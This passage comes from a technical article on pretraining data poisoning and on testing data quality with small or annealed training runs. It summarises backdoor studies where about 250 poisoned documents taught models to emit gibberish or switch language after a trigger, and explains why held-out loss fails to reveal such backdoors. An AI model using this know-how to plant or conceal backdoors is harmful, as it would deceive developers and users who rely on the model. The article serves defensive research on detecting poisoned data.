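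In a real language model, they suggest, the length of training acts as the cap. Training quickly settles the directions in which the loss curves steeply and takes much longer over the nearly flat ones. Poison has most leverage in the flat directions, where a weak push moves the parameters a long way. Their formula for the damage after a training time T has several terms, which reduce to

Δ ≈ c₁(T) × ε + c₂(T) × ε²

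The first part covers incomplete learning of the clean text, poison learned earlier in the run, and any mismatch between the training and held-out text. The second part is the effect of the poison alone. If runs with less poison are longer in the right proportion, the two parts stay in balance and a fractional exponent appears.

Halder and colleagues checked one assumption of this argument by measuring the curvature of a 168-million-parameter model after 3 billion tokens. They found many nearly flat directions, as the argument requires, and estimated that their number falls off with an exponent of 0.33. With the neutral values they chose for the other constants, *a* would be about 1.14, which is consistent with the slopes above 1 in the larger models. They present the mechanism only as plausible because several of its assumptions remain untested.

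There is a gap between the mechanism and the measurements, however, because each fitted line compares different poison rates at nearly the same point in training, within 15% of a target number of tokens. When T is fixed, the formula is a linear term plus a quadratic one, which can easily look like a fractional power. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 10, the damage is 1.1% at a poison rate of 1% and 20% at a rate of 10%. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot has a slope of 1.26.

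A measured slope between 1 and 2 is therefore weak evidence for the rare-example mechanism. Tests at lower poison rates could help distinguish the explanations, because the slope of the sum would drift towards 1, while the slope of a true power law would stay the same. Halder and colleagues say low rates need more experiments.

The sum cannot explain slopes below 1 if both its terms are positive. Halder and colleagues attribute the falling slopes in small models to a crossover time at which the damage no longer depends on the poison rate. But the crossover time differs for each rate, so this explanation works only if the length of training also changes with the dose.

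### Noise in the baseline and a trigger in the poison

Seed noise could more simply explain some of the low slopes. Halder and colleagues describe one poisoned model and one clean baseline for each poison rate, with no repeat runs. If all the poisoned models of one size share a baseline, an unusually good baseline adds the same amount to the measured damage at every rate.

Suppose poisoning a fraction ε of the data truly raises the loss by 10ε² nats, which is 0.1 at a poison rate of 10% and 0.001 at 1%. If the clean model's final loss is 0.005 nats below the average across seeds, the measured increases become about 0.105 and 0.006, and the slope on a log-log plot drops from 2 to 1.24. A clean model with an unusually high loss would make the slope too steep, or make the poison appear to help at low rates. Training several clean models with different seeds would show how much this variation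 affects the results.

The fixed trigger is a more basic obstacle to applying the law to ordinary bad data. Since every poisoned chat contains the trigger, a model can learn to produce gibberish after it and ordinary text everywhere else. The chat format also sets the poison apart from most web pages. Once the model has learned the distinction, more poison may do little further harm to its predictions on clean text. This could partly explain the slopes near 0 late in training, though the experiment doesn't test this.

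Most accidental damage has no such marker. If a bug scrambles the second half of ordinary documents, nothing in the first half signals the change, so the model may learn to predict gibberish in the middle of normal text. The same number of bad tokens could then do more damage than the fitted law predicts. Fluent articles full of false statements can also be more harmful than gibberish, because a model can distinguish random characters from normal text after a few tokens but can't easily distinguish false articles from true ones.

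Runs with the same replies but no trigger would show how much the trigger protects the model. Halder and colleagues already measured each poisoned model's loss on a second held-out set that contained poison, but their scaling plots use only the clean set. Comparing losses on the two sets would show when the model learns to treat the poison separately and whether the slope changes at the same time.

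Poisoning with French replies differs from poisoning with gibberish because French is a real language, and a model may benefit from learning it. Perplexity on held-out C4 text rose with the dose of French, as it did with gibberish, but a developer building a bilingual model might accept this rise in exchange for better French. The rise shows only that the training text has become less like the held-out text, and someone still has to look at the data to decide whether that is a fault.

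### A backdoor depends on the number of documents

Halder and colleagues chose higher poison rates than backdoor studies use because they wanted to measure a decline in general quality, which takes much more poison than a backdoor does. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after they fine-tuned the models into chatbots.

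The most robust attack made the model answer a trigger with gibberish. It still worked after fine-tuning when Zhang and colleagues cut the poison rate to 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish no more often than clean ones, and benchmark scores did not differ significantly.

The researchers set the poison as a share of the data and trained every model on the same amount of text, so their experiment could not show whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 100 million tokens, which would be a real obstacle for most attackers.

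In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities separated the two possibilities in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models got far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

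The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model size. The test measured the perplexity of text that the model generated after the trigger, and a rise of more than 50 meant visible gibberish. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 in all the models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

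The number of poisoned documents needed is not exactly constant across model sizes. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 2-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents began producing gibberish about 45% of the way through training, while the 600-million-parameter model did so only after about 75%. With 500 documents, all four sizes began at nearly the same stage of training. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

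The researchers found that their English-to-German backdoor also depended on the number of poisoned samples. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, and fine-tuning the model to answer German questions in English almost removed it.

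### Why the average loss misses a backdoor

One of several tests of clean performance measured the perplexity of text that the models trained from scratch generated without the trigger. In Anthropic's charts, this perplexity stayed low and steady, at roughly 25 to 50 for the 600-million-parameter model and below about 30 for the two largest. The test is coarse because a 1% change in a perplexity of 30 is only 0.3, too small to see on charts that run into the hundreds. It also measures text the model wrote itself, not its loss on held-out text.

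*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports a benchmark comparison with a similar result. The researchers trained a late checkpoint of Pythia 6.9B on five batches made up entirely of poison, then on 995 clean ones. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks ranged from 1.0 percentage point below the original model's to 0.6 above, and it continued ordinary English prompts in English as reliably as before. These results support the finding for the from-scratch models only indirectly, because they come from a resumed run with a different backdoor.

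Right after poisoning, the Pythia models sometimes switched language in response to strings that merely resembled the trigger. This was one possible warning sign, because a tester could find such a string by chance more easily than the exact trigger. With more clean training, this behavior largely disappeared, but much of the backdoor remained.

Neither backdoor study measured small changes in held-out loss, as Halder and colleagues did, but a rough calculation suggests that the changes would be too small to detect. Under the invented law from the table with a = 1, a poison rate of 1% raises perplexity by 1%, so the 13-billion-parameter model's poison rate would raise it by 0.00016%. Even with a = 0.5, the rise would be only 0.04%, or 0.0004 nats. The seed noise between two runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* is about 0.012 nats, 30 times as large. This calculation extends the law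 far below the poison rates at which anyone has tested it, but it would have to be badly wrong for the damage to be detectable.

Larger corpora make the problem worse. If an attacker plants n documents of t tokens each in a corpus of D tokens, the poison rate is nt/D, and the damage to clean text is

Δ ≈ C × (nt/D)^a

For fixed C and a, this shrinks as D grows, but the backdoor still works with about the same n. Under the invented linear law, raising the 600-million-parameter model's perplexity by 1% would take almost 300 times as much poison as the backdoor needed. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it would take over 6,000 times as much.

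Adding the trigger to the held-out text would do little to expose the backdoor if the developer checked only the average loss. A backdoored model predicts random tokens after the trigger, so its loss on ordinary text there might rise from 2.3 nats to nearly 12. The average would rise by 0.01 nats only if about one held-out token in 950 followed the trigger. A developer who knew the trigger could instead compare the model's output with and without it, which would reveal the backdoor immediately.

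Some targeted attacks need no trigger. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used poison to make models favour one product over a competitor, or wrongly answer factual comparisons such as which of two mountains is taller. The bias persisted after fine-tuning and affected anyone who asked about those subjects. Like ruining a model's knowledge of a single drug, this kind of attack would barely change the average loss.

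An attacker who wants to lower a model's general quality needs far more text. Under the linear law, raising the perplexity of a model the size of SmolLM3, with its 11 trillion training tokens, by 1% would take a poison rate of 1%, or 110 billion tokens. That is about 65 million documents at the average length of the poisoned documents in the 2025 study. The 1% rate is also nearly eight times the 0.13% of web pages in Graf and colleagues' estimate for planted comments, and a comment fills only part of a page. An insider or a software bug could add that much bad text to the finished shards far more easily.

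## Ranking 25 training corpora with small models

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in Berkeley used small training runs to protect a spam filter from poisoned email. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they trained the filter with and without each new message and rejected any message that made it worse on held-out mail, a method they called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). Language model developers now make much the same comparison between whole corpora, and AI2 has measured how often the corpus that does better at small scale also does better at a larger one.

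### Reject On Negative Impact

The filter, SpamBayes, gives every word a score based on the messages it has trained on:

score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word w. A score of 1 means the word has appeared only in spam. An attacker can exploit this with a dictionary attack, sending spam that contains tens of thousands of common words. After training on that spam, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam. In one version, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

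To test a message, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random. They trained the filter with and without the message being tested, counted the mistakes on the validation messages, and averaged the difference over five draws. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack message without a false alarm.

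A single message has a visible effect because the training set is tiny. Suppose a word occurs in one of 10 legitimate messages and in none of 10 spam messages, so its score is 0. One dictionary message raises the score to 0.48. If the word is equally common in a set of 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, the same dictionary message raises its score only to 0.002. Testing a suspect shard by itself in a small run has the same advantage, because the rest of the corpus doesn't dilute the shard's effect.

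RONI failed against a focused attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one future email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the email is likely to use. When the attacker sent 300 such messages and guessed only 30% of the target's words correctly, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. Nelson and colleagues found that RONI could not distinguish these messages from ordinary spam, because the email they affected was not in the validation set. Held-out loss misses a backdoor for the same reason, since the held-out data does not contain the trigger.

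Attackers can also make each poisoned example less harmful. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found that RONI missed most attack examples that each had a small effect. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) reported that RONI raised the error of regression models by 18.11% compared with no defence.

Nobody could run this test on each document in a modern corpus. At 1,000 tokens per document, SmolLM3's 11 trillion training tokens would be 11 billion documents, each needing its own training runs. Developers therefore compare whole shards or corpora. They also run the test on a much smaller model than the one they want to learn about.

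### 1,050 models

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which corpus is best for a larger one. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from about 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. Each full run used about 100 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on 100 billion tokens. To save compute, they stopped the second and third runs early at every size except the largest. The project used about 820,000 H100 GPU hours.

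The corpora included web collections such as C4, FineWeb and DCLM, and variants of them. Some variants left out one source, such as code or Reddit. Others used stricter quality filters or mixed two collections in different proportions.

For each pair of corpora, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the small models picked the same winner as the 1-billion-parameter models. The winner at the large size was the corpus with the higher average accuracy over ten multiple-choice benchmarks and three seeds. They defined

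decision accuracy = pairs with the same winner at both sizes / all pairs

The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, and guessing would order about 150 of them correctly. Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% correctly, or 240 pairs. A run of this size takes about 2% of the compute of a run at 1 billion parameters, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute. An unfinished run of a larger model predicted the winner about as well as a finished run of a smaller model that used the same compute. A developer can therefore stop a test partway and still get a usable answer.

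A scaling law might be expected to do better, since it follows each corpus over several sizes. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions. Their standard one predicts the loss L from the compute C, then the accuracy from the loss:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The other letters are constants fitted to the small runs. None of the eight versions chose corpora more accurately than a ranking at one size that used the same amount of compute. The best version's predictions of the large model's accuracy were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, enough to reverse the order of two corpora whose accuracies differ by less than that. The large models' accuracy also varied between seeds, and for some corpora the standard deviation reached 2 points on most benchmarks.

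### Why probabilities work better than accuracy

Small models get most hard questions wrong whatever they trained on, so their accuracy is a weak measure of data quality. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the right answer to a question and 0.05 to a wrong one. Training on a better corpus raises the probability of the right answer to 0.04. The model still picks the wrong answer, so its accuracy is unchanged even though the right answer has become twice as likely.

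Magnusson and colleagues therefore also scored the small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, adjusted for its length. These scores predicted more than 80% of the winners on MMLU, HellaSwag and several other benchmarks with 0.01% of the large model's compute, about enough to train a 10-million-parameter model on a billion tokens. On two programming benchmarks, accuracy at small scale was almost useless for choosing a corpus, but the probability of the correct answer predicted about 80% of the winners. It didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

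A score is useful for choosing data if it differs much more between corpora than between seeds. Scoring with probabilities instead of accuracy often increased the differences between corpora or reduced those between seeds. This advantage disappears once a test run uses more than about a tenth of the large run's compute, and accuracy then tends to be better at predicting which corpus will win.

The total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the correct answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total reflects how much text about the subject the model was trained on. This is a weakness for a developer looking for poison, because a shard full of false statements about medicine could make both right and wrong medical answers more probable. A measure that subtracts the probability of wrong answers would be a better check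 for false statements, even if it ranks ordinary corpora less well at small scale.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended this work with the same 25 corpora in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They ran expert-written solutions through each small model and measured how well it predicted each token, including whether the expert's next token was among its top five predictions and how uncertain it was. They averaged these values across tokens, in some versions giving more weight to rare words or uncertain points. Combining ten measures with eight weightings gave 80 possible scores. The best scores ranked the corpora as well as direct benchmark testing that used roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

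In a separate test on 18 finished reasoning models from six families, loss on ordinary web text had a rank correlation of 0.36 with benchmark results, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A combination of the new scores reached 0.81. The models differed in much more than their data, so loss may well be a better guide when only the data changes. Patel and colleagues also chose their scores in that test by checking them against known benchmark results. A developer looking for poison would need examples of poisoned models to do the same.

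### What an 80% hit rate means for one decision

Suppose a developer trains one 150-million-parameter model on the usual mixture and another on the same mixture plus a new shard, and the model with the shard does worse. If the shard was equally likely to help or harm the large model, and the test is right 80% of the time in both cases, there is an 80% chance that the shard would harm the large model. A developer who follows the test would wrongly accept or reject one shard in five on average.

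Harmful shards are probably less common than that. Suppose 50 of 1,000 shards would harm the large model. The test rejects 40 of them and misses 10, but it also rejects 190 of the 950 good shards, so only 17% of the rejected shards are harmful. The test is too inaccurate to justify discarding the shards it rejects, but it is accurate enough for choosing which 230 to examine more closely.

Repeating the test helps only if the errors come from chance. Taking the majority result of three independent tests would raise the hit rate from 80% to 90%. But if a shard helps a small model and harms a large one, every repetition will give the same wrong answer.

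The 80% is also an average over easy and difficult pairs. If two corpora differ in true loss by Δ, and seed noise has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that one run on each puts them in the right order is

P = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses the seed noise of 0.0082 nats from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, which comes from one small set-up.

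| True difference in loss (nats) | Chance of the right order |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 99.5% |
| 0.02 | 96% |
| 0.01 | 81% |
| 0.005 | 67% |
| 0.001 | 53% |

Two unrelated web corpora can easily differ by more than 0.03 nats in held-out loss. A lightly poisoned corpus may differ from its clean version by only 0.001 nats, and comparing them is then hardly better than chance.

### A small change in the learning rate can reverse a ranking

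Wang and colleagues have a different objection to *DataDecide*, which sets the learning rate and batch size by a formula based on model size. Every corpus therefore gets the same settings. That looks fair, but the team that trains the large model will tune the settings for whichever corpus it receives. The best corpus is then the one with the lowest held-out loss after tuning:

best corpus = argmin over corpora of (min over settings of the held-out loss)

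A corpus can rank poorly in a small training run because the fixed learning rate doesn't suit it. Wang and colleagues mixed good and poor web text, as rated by an automatic filter, in six proportions. At a learning rate of 0.003, the mixture with 70% good text appeared best. When they tuned the rate for each mixture, the one with equal parts of each beat it by more than 0.05 nats. At rates below 0.001, the small models gave the correct ranking.

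Their remedy is to train the small models at a much lower learning rate, typically between 0.00001 and 0.000001. The models then learn too slowly to be useful in themselves, but they don't need to perform well to rank the data.

The 23 data recipes the team tested varied in sources, quality filtering and removal of duplicates. The small models had 70 to 125 million parameters and came from three model families. The large ones had 774 million or 1 billion parameters, and the team tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each recipe. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

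At standard learning rates, the small models' rankings correlated below 0.75 with those from the tuned 774-million-parameter model. At learning rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 in all three families. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, decision accuracy rose from less than 78% to about 88%, so around one decision in eight would still be wrong. A team that carried forward only the top few recipes from tests at the standard rate could end up with a final model more than 0.25 nats worse than the best one available.

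The slow runs' rankings also varied less between seeds, and one set of small models already had a correlation above 0.95 after 27% of its planned updates. But the learning rate can't be reduced indefinitely, because in 32-bit arithmetic an update of less than about one ten-millionth of a parameter's value is lost to rounding.

Wang and colleagues give a condition for how low the rate must be. In the earlier formula for a single update, write a for v·g, the agreement between a dataset's gradient and that of the held-out loss, and b for the curvature term gᵀHg. Ignoring the noise from sampling batches, the ranking of two datasets is safe if

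η ≪ 2 |a₁ − a₂| / |b₁ − b₂|

A lower poison rate doesn't require a lower learning rate. A slightly poisoned copy has almost the same a as the clean corpus, but it also has almost the same b. If p is the gradient on the poison and ε is the poison rate, the gradient on the mixture is g + ε(p − g). The difference in a is then ε v·(p − g), and the difference in b is about 2ε gᵀH(p − g), so ε cancels out of their ratio. A lower poison rate does make the difference in loss smaller, and a low learning rate shrinks it further. The ranking experiments don't show whether seed noise shrinks even faster as the learning rate falls, which would make slight damage easier to see.

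The proof covers a much simpler model, in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the second layer learns. If such a model is wide enough and trains for long enough at a low enough learning rate, it ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would. The proof assumes that every input has exactly one correct output. Ordinary text breaks this assumption because many words can follow the same sentence, and random gibberish breaks it completely.

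Wang and colleagues tested no target model larger than 1 billion parameters and trained on each text only once. They leave repeated data and planned changes of mixture, such as a cooldown, to future work. They also didn't study how small the test model can be relative to the large one. Small test runs may also miss the effects of poisoned data. Halder and colleagues found that the relation between the dose of poison and the damage changed during training, so a model that has barely learned anything may not show damage that would appear late in a full run.

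### How two corpora swap places as models grow

Tuning doesn't remove every reversal. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text. The models had between 100 million and 8 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. For each version they fitted a scaling law of the form

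L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss due to limited model size, the second is due to limited data, and E is the irreducible error. (The paper's introductory formula attaches A and B the other way round; this is the order in its plots.)

Filtering, deduplicating and rewriting text changed every constant in the law. Versions with a larger exponent usually also had a larger coefficient. Their loss therefore tends to start higher and fall faster, so the loss curves of two versions can cross.

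Two of their mixtures show how this happens. Both combine ordinary web pages with pages that a language model rewrote as questions and answers. The last two columns give the formula's results using their fitted constants, first for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, then for one the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

| Rewritten text | A | α | B | β | E | Loss, small model | Loss, large model |
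|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 14,201 | 0.48 | 4,194 | 0.337 | 1.53 | 3.63 | 1.72 |
| 33% | 5,445 | 0.41 | 4,791 | 0.341 | 1.41 | 3.99 | 1.66 |

With the small model, the mixture with more rewritten text has a loss 0.37 nats lower, mostly because its model-size term is 0.68 instead of 1.11. With the large model, both model-size terms are below 0.1, so the difference in E, which hardly mattered for the small model, gives the other mixture a loss 0.06 nats lower. The forecast for the large model extrapolates far beyond the 8-billion-parameter models trained for the study, so the exact figures are doubtful.

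Smaller experiments have directly measured a ranking that reverses with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) varied how often models trained on the same Wikipedia-derived text. Models with 35 million parameters had a lower held-out loss after 36 repetitions than after 24, but at 80 million parameters the loss was lower after 24, by 0.139 nats, or about 15% in perplexity. A plausible reason is that larger models memorise repeated text more readily. A fault that duplicates a shard could therefore appear to help in a small test but harm the real run.

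Ardalani and colleagues recommend comparing fitted curves instead of relying on one small model size. In *DataDecide*, fitted curves did no better than a single size. The two findings are compatible, because the step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is short and most pairs of corpora kept their order over it. The step to a production model is much longer. SmolLM3, which is still small by current standards, used about 280 times as much training compute as the largest *DataDecide* models. Over that distance more curves can cross, but errors in fitting them also grow.

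The same formula suggests that some damage, such as the harm from junk that only displaces clean text, fades with scale. With the constants for the 33% mixture, losing 1% of the clean tokens raises the small model's loss by about 0.005 nats and the large model's by only 0.0005. Poison that raised E by 0.005 would raise both models' loss by that amount. These two cases can't be distinguished by a small test at one size.

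### A corpus against a damaged copy of itself

*DataDecide* and the studies by Wang and Ardalani compare unpoisoned corpora that developers might choose between. To detect poison, a developer has to compare a corpus with a slightly damaged copy of itself. This should be easier in one way, because the two have the same sources, style and duplicates, and probably suit nearly the same learning rate. But the difference in loss between them can be far smaller than the differences between unpoisoned corpora.

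Halder and colleagues made this kind of comparison with poison that carried a trigger. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) used random tokens instead in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's architecture on a clean web corpus of 8 billion tokens and on copies in which random tokens made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They then measured the loss on clean held-out text from the same corpus.

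The loss rose by only 0.2% with 5% gibberish and by about 1% with 20%. If the clean model's loss was about 3 nats, which is typical for a model of this size on web text, these increases are 0.006 and 0.03 nats. On a log-log plot, a line through the two points has a slope of about 1.2, within the range that Halder and colleagues found. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on two rounded figures from single runs.

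Part of the increase came from having less clean text. When Ru and colleagues compared models that had trained on equal amounts of clean text, the gap was even smaller. They explain the weak effect by the fact that random tokens look nothing like ordinary text. The model can treat the two separately, and there is little to gain from learning the gibberish. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of p_c in clean text and p_n in gibberish. To raise p_n by a small amount ε/k, it has to lower p_c by ε, where k is very large. If a share α of the data is gibberish, this exchange increases the average loss as long as

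α < k p_n / (p_c + k p_n)

Below that share, the best model for the mixture is also the best model for clean text. In this simplified account, gibberish does harm mainly because real training is limited. The account doesn't apply to unmarked damage inside ordinary documents.

The choice of held-out text also changed the result. On scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, the models trained with gibberish had a lower loss than the clean model. A developer who used only those texts would have concluded that the gibberish was good data. Seed noise could explain the difference, because Ru and colleagues trained only one model for each dose. Or the gibberish may have discouraged memorisation, since their settings imply about 25 passes over the corpus.

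Benchmark accuracy did not reveal the gibberish either. Ru and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations of text and tested them on four tasks. Average accuracy was 71.16% for the clean model and 71.26% for the one with 20% gibberish. When they drew the 5% of random tokens from a narrow part of the vocabulary, the loss on clean text was lower than with ordinary gibberish, but average accuracy fell to 69.78%. That drop disappeared with a slightly more complex classifier.

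Two other studies use damaged copies for different purposes. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) inserted random tokens into documents from part of the data mixture for Meta's Llama 4, damage closer to what a software bug might cause. It measured how often training became unstable, a much larger effect than a slight rise in held-out loss. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) corrupted C4 by controlled amounts and trained 160-million-parameter models with three seeds, scoring them on clean held-out text. A detection study would need almost the same design, but this study tested a way to make models more resistant to noise.

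There appears to be no equivalent of *DataDecide* for damaged data. Such a study would train many clean and many poisoned models at several sizes, then count how often a small test missed the poison, raised a false alarm, or disagreed with the large model. The clean models would be needed to show how large a difference arises by chance.

Ru and colleagues' results give an idea of how many runs detection requires. With the seed noise from the table, a developer would need about 15 runs on each version for a gap of 0.006 nats to be twice its standard error. If the damage continued to fall along the same line, detecting 1% gibberish would take about 650 runs on each. Giving both versions the same seed might not reduce these numbers much, since changing the data order alone caused nearly as much noise as a completely new seed. Testing the suspect shard at a higher concentration would take less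 compute, whether training starts from scratch or from a partly trained checkpoint.

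## Testing a new data source on a partly trained model

A developer can test a suspect shard with an annealing run instead of training a model from scratch. The run starts from a checkpoint already trained on plenty of ordinary text and continues briefly on a mixture with a large share of the new shard. If the shard is harmful, the resulting model should perform worse than a control trained from the same checkpoint on only the old data.

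A partly trained model can also be evaluated on harder benchmarks. *Zyda-2* (2024), which describes a 5-trillion-token dataset, tested data on a 2.7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 3 trillion tokens. The model scored well above chance on MMLU, and its scores changed more clearly with the data than those of small models trained from scratch.

### The steps of an annealing run

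*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta tested new datasets on a partly trained model. Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture, while lowering the learning rate linearly to zero. Meta found this more efficient than fitting a scaling law for every small dataset.

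Lowering the learning rate, as in a cooldown, improves the model whatever data it is trained on, because large updates keep the loss higher than it needs to be.

AI2's report on its OLMo 2 models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), shows how much the choice of baseline matters. AI2 continued training a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint for 50 billion tokens on the original mixture, and its average on a set of multiple-choice tests rose from 69.6 to 74.0. Training on a mixture with more strictly filtered web text instead raised the average to 73.5. That is 3.9 points above the checkpoint but half a point below the control run on the original mixture, a difference that may be due to chance.

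The control run also has to use as many tokens as the test run. In AI2's *Olmo 3* (2025), a control on web text alone scored 16.0 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, after 10 billion tokens, while another scored 7.9 after 5 billion.

*KletterMix* (2026), a report on a German dataset, describes five well-controlled runs of 12 billion tokens each, all starting from the same OLMo 3 checkpoint. The runs differed only in how much of an existing dataset the German data replaced. Each run fitted on one machine with eight processors.

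Starting all runs from the same checkpoint removes the noise from random initial weights, but the data order still varies. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, AI2 ran the last stage of training on high-quality data twice with different seeds, then averaged the two models' parameters. The averaged model beat one run by 2.9 points on mathematics and the other by 1.6, so the two runs differed by 1.3 points. On one school mathematics test they differed by about 3 points, so a gap of that size between a test run and its control run could be due to chance.

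### How Hugging Face tested data for SmolLM3

Hugging Face ran its from-scratch data ablations for SmolLM3's first stage at full model size because smaller models might, for example, struggle with many languages that a larger model could learn without getting worse at anything else.

Hugging Face used these tests to identify a harmful mixture. Earlier research had recommended 25% code, but at that share, scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and a science test fell significantly. With 10% code, the English scores were no better than with none. Hugging Face still kept code in the mixture because it wanted a model that could program. The final share in the first stage was 12%, according to *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's announcement of the model.

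Code took a quarter of a fixed token budget, which left less room for English text. Nothing suggests that the code files were faulty, but a developer looking only at the scores could not have ruled out a corrupt shard.

Hugging Face added scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer pages for variety, although they had no visible effect on performance. A lightly poisoned version of one of these sources could easily have passed the same test.

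For the later stages, Hugging Face switched to annealing runs, which continued training from a checkpoint at about 7 trillion tokens for 50 billion more. To test MegaMath, a large mathematics dataset, it trained on a mix of 60% MegaMath and 40% first-stage data. At the main run's throughput per processor, such a test takes roughly 1,250 processor-hours.

MegaMath was then used in the second stage, where all the mathematics data together made up 10% of the mixture. Its share of the test mixture was therefore at least six times its share in the second stage.

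### What a larger share gains

The gain is greater for a small source. Suppose a source will supply 0.5% of the final mixture and a developer tests it at 60%, which is 120 times as much. If 1% of its tokens are gibberish, the poison rate is 0.6% in the test but only 0.005% in the full run. Under the power law that Halder and colleagues fitted, the larger share multiplies the damage by

(share in the test / share in the final mixture)^a

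This is 120 if a = 1, 14,400 if a = 2 and about 11 if a = 0.5.

Under the invented linear law from the earlier table, the gibberish would raise perplexity by 0.6% in the test and by 0.005% in the full run. Even if the whole source were gibberish, perplexity in the full run would rise by only 0.5%. These figures are rough because Halder and colleagues trained their models from scratch, and a model that has already been trained on trillions of clean tokens may respond differently.

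The test is also very short, at 50 billion tokens, or under 0.5% of an 11-trillion-token run. If the source makes up 60% of the test data, the model trains on 30 billion tokens from it. That is about half the 55 billion it would train on in the full run, where the source would be spread much more thinly among the other data.

In one of AI2's OLMo 2 experiments, the amount of mathematics data mattered more than its share of the mixture. Two runs each used about 200 million tokens of mathematics, which made up 35% of one mixture and 12% of the other. Scores on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 28.5 to 63.5 with the first mixture and to 61.0 with the second. However, this data closely matched the test, and damage from bad data might depend more on its share of the mixture.

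### What AI2 and Marin measured

AI2 calls its short tests microanneals. For OLMo 2 it ran 19 of them, mostly on about half mathematics and half web text. Together they used 130 billion tokens, less than three full annealing runs of 50 billion tokens each would use. AI2 tracked scores on MMLU and on 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared them with the checkpoint's scores before annealing.

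One dataset contained school mathematics problems with answers written as computer code. After training on it, the model's score on the 200 questions fell from 28.5 to 25.0. When AI2 used a version that another model had rewritten as ordinary conversation, the score rose to 65.5, a gain too large to be chance. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* concludes that the code version made the model worse at these problems, but the drop was only seven questions and could well be chance. The standard error of a 28.5% score on 200 questions is about 3.2 points, and the score also fell to 27.0 in the longer run on the original mixture.

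AI2 improved the method for Olmo 3. A standard microanneal now mixes 5 billion tokens of new data with 5 billion tokens of web text, and AI2 compares the result with a control trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. The comparison also makes side effects easier to see. For example, multiple-choice questions made from Reddit posts raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the score on a harder mathematics test from 6.1 to 4.5.

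To test new data sources, Marin, the open project behind Marin 8B, used a mix of about 70% old data and 30% new, with a control on the old data alone. Its results show why a developer should not rely on loss alone. Adding more text from supposedly high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, lowered the loss on similar held-out text but also lowered benchmark scores. Marin attributes the lower scores to these sources having fewer multiple-choice questions and similar formats than the wider web, which gives the model less practice at the kinds of tasks benchmarks use.

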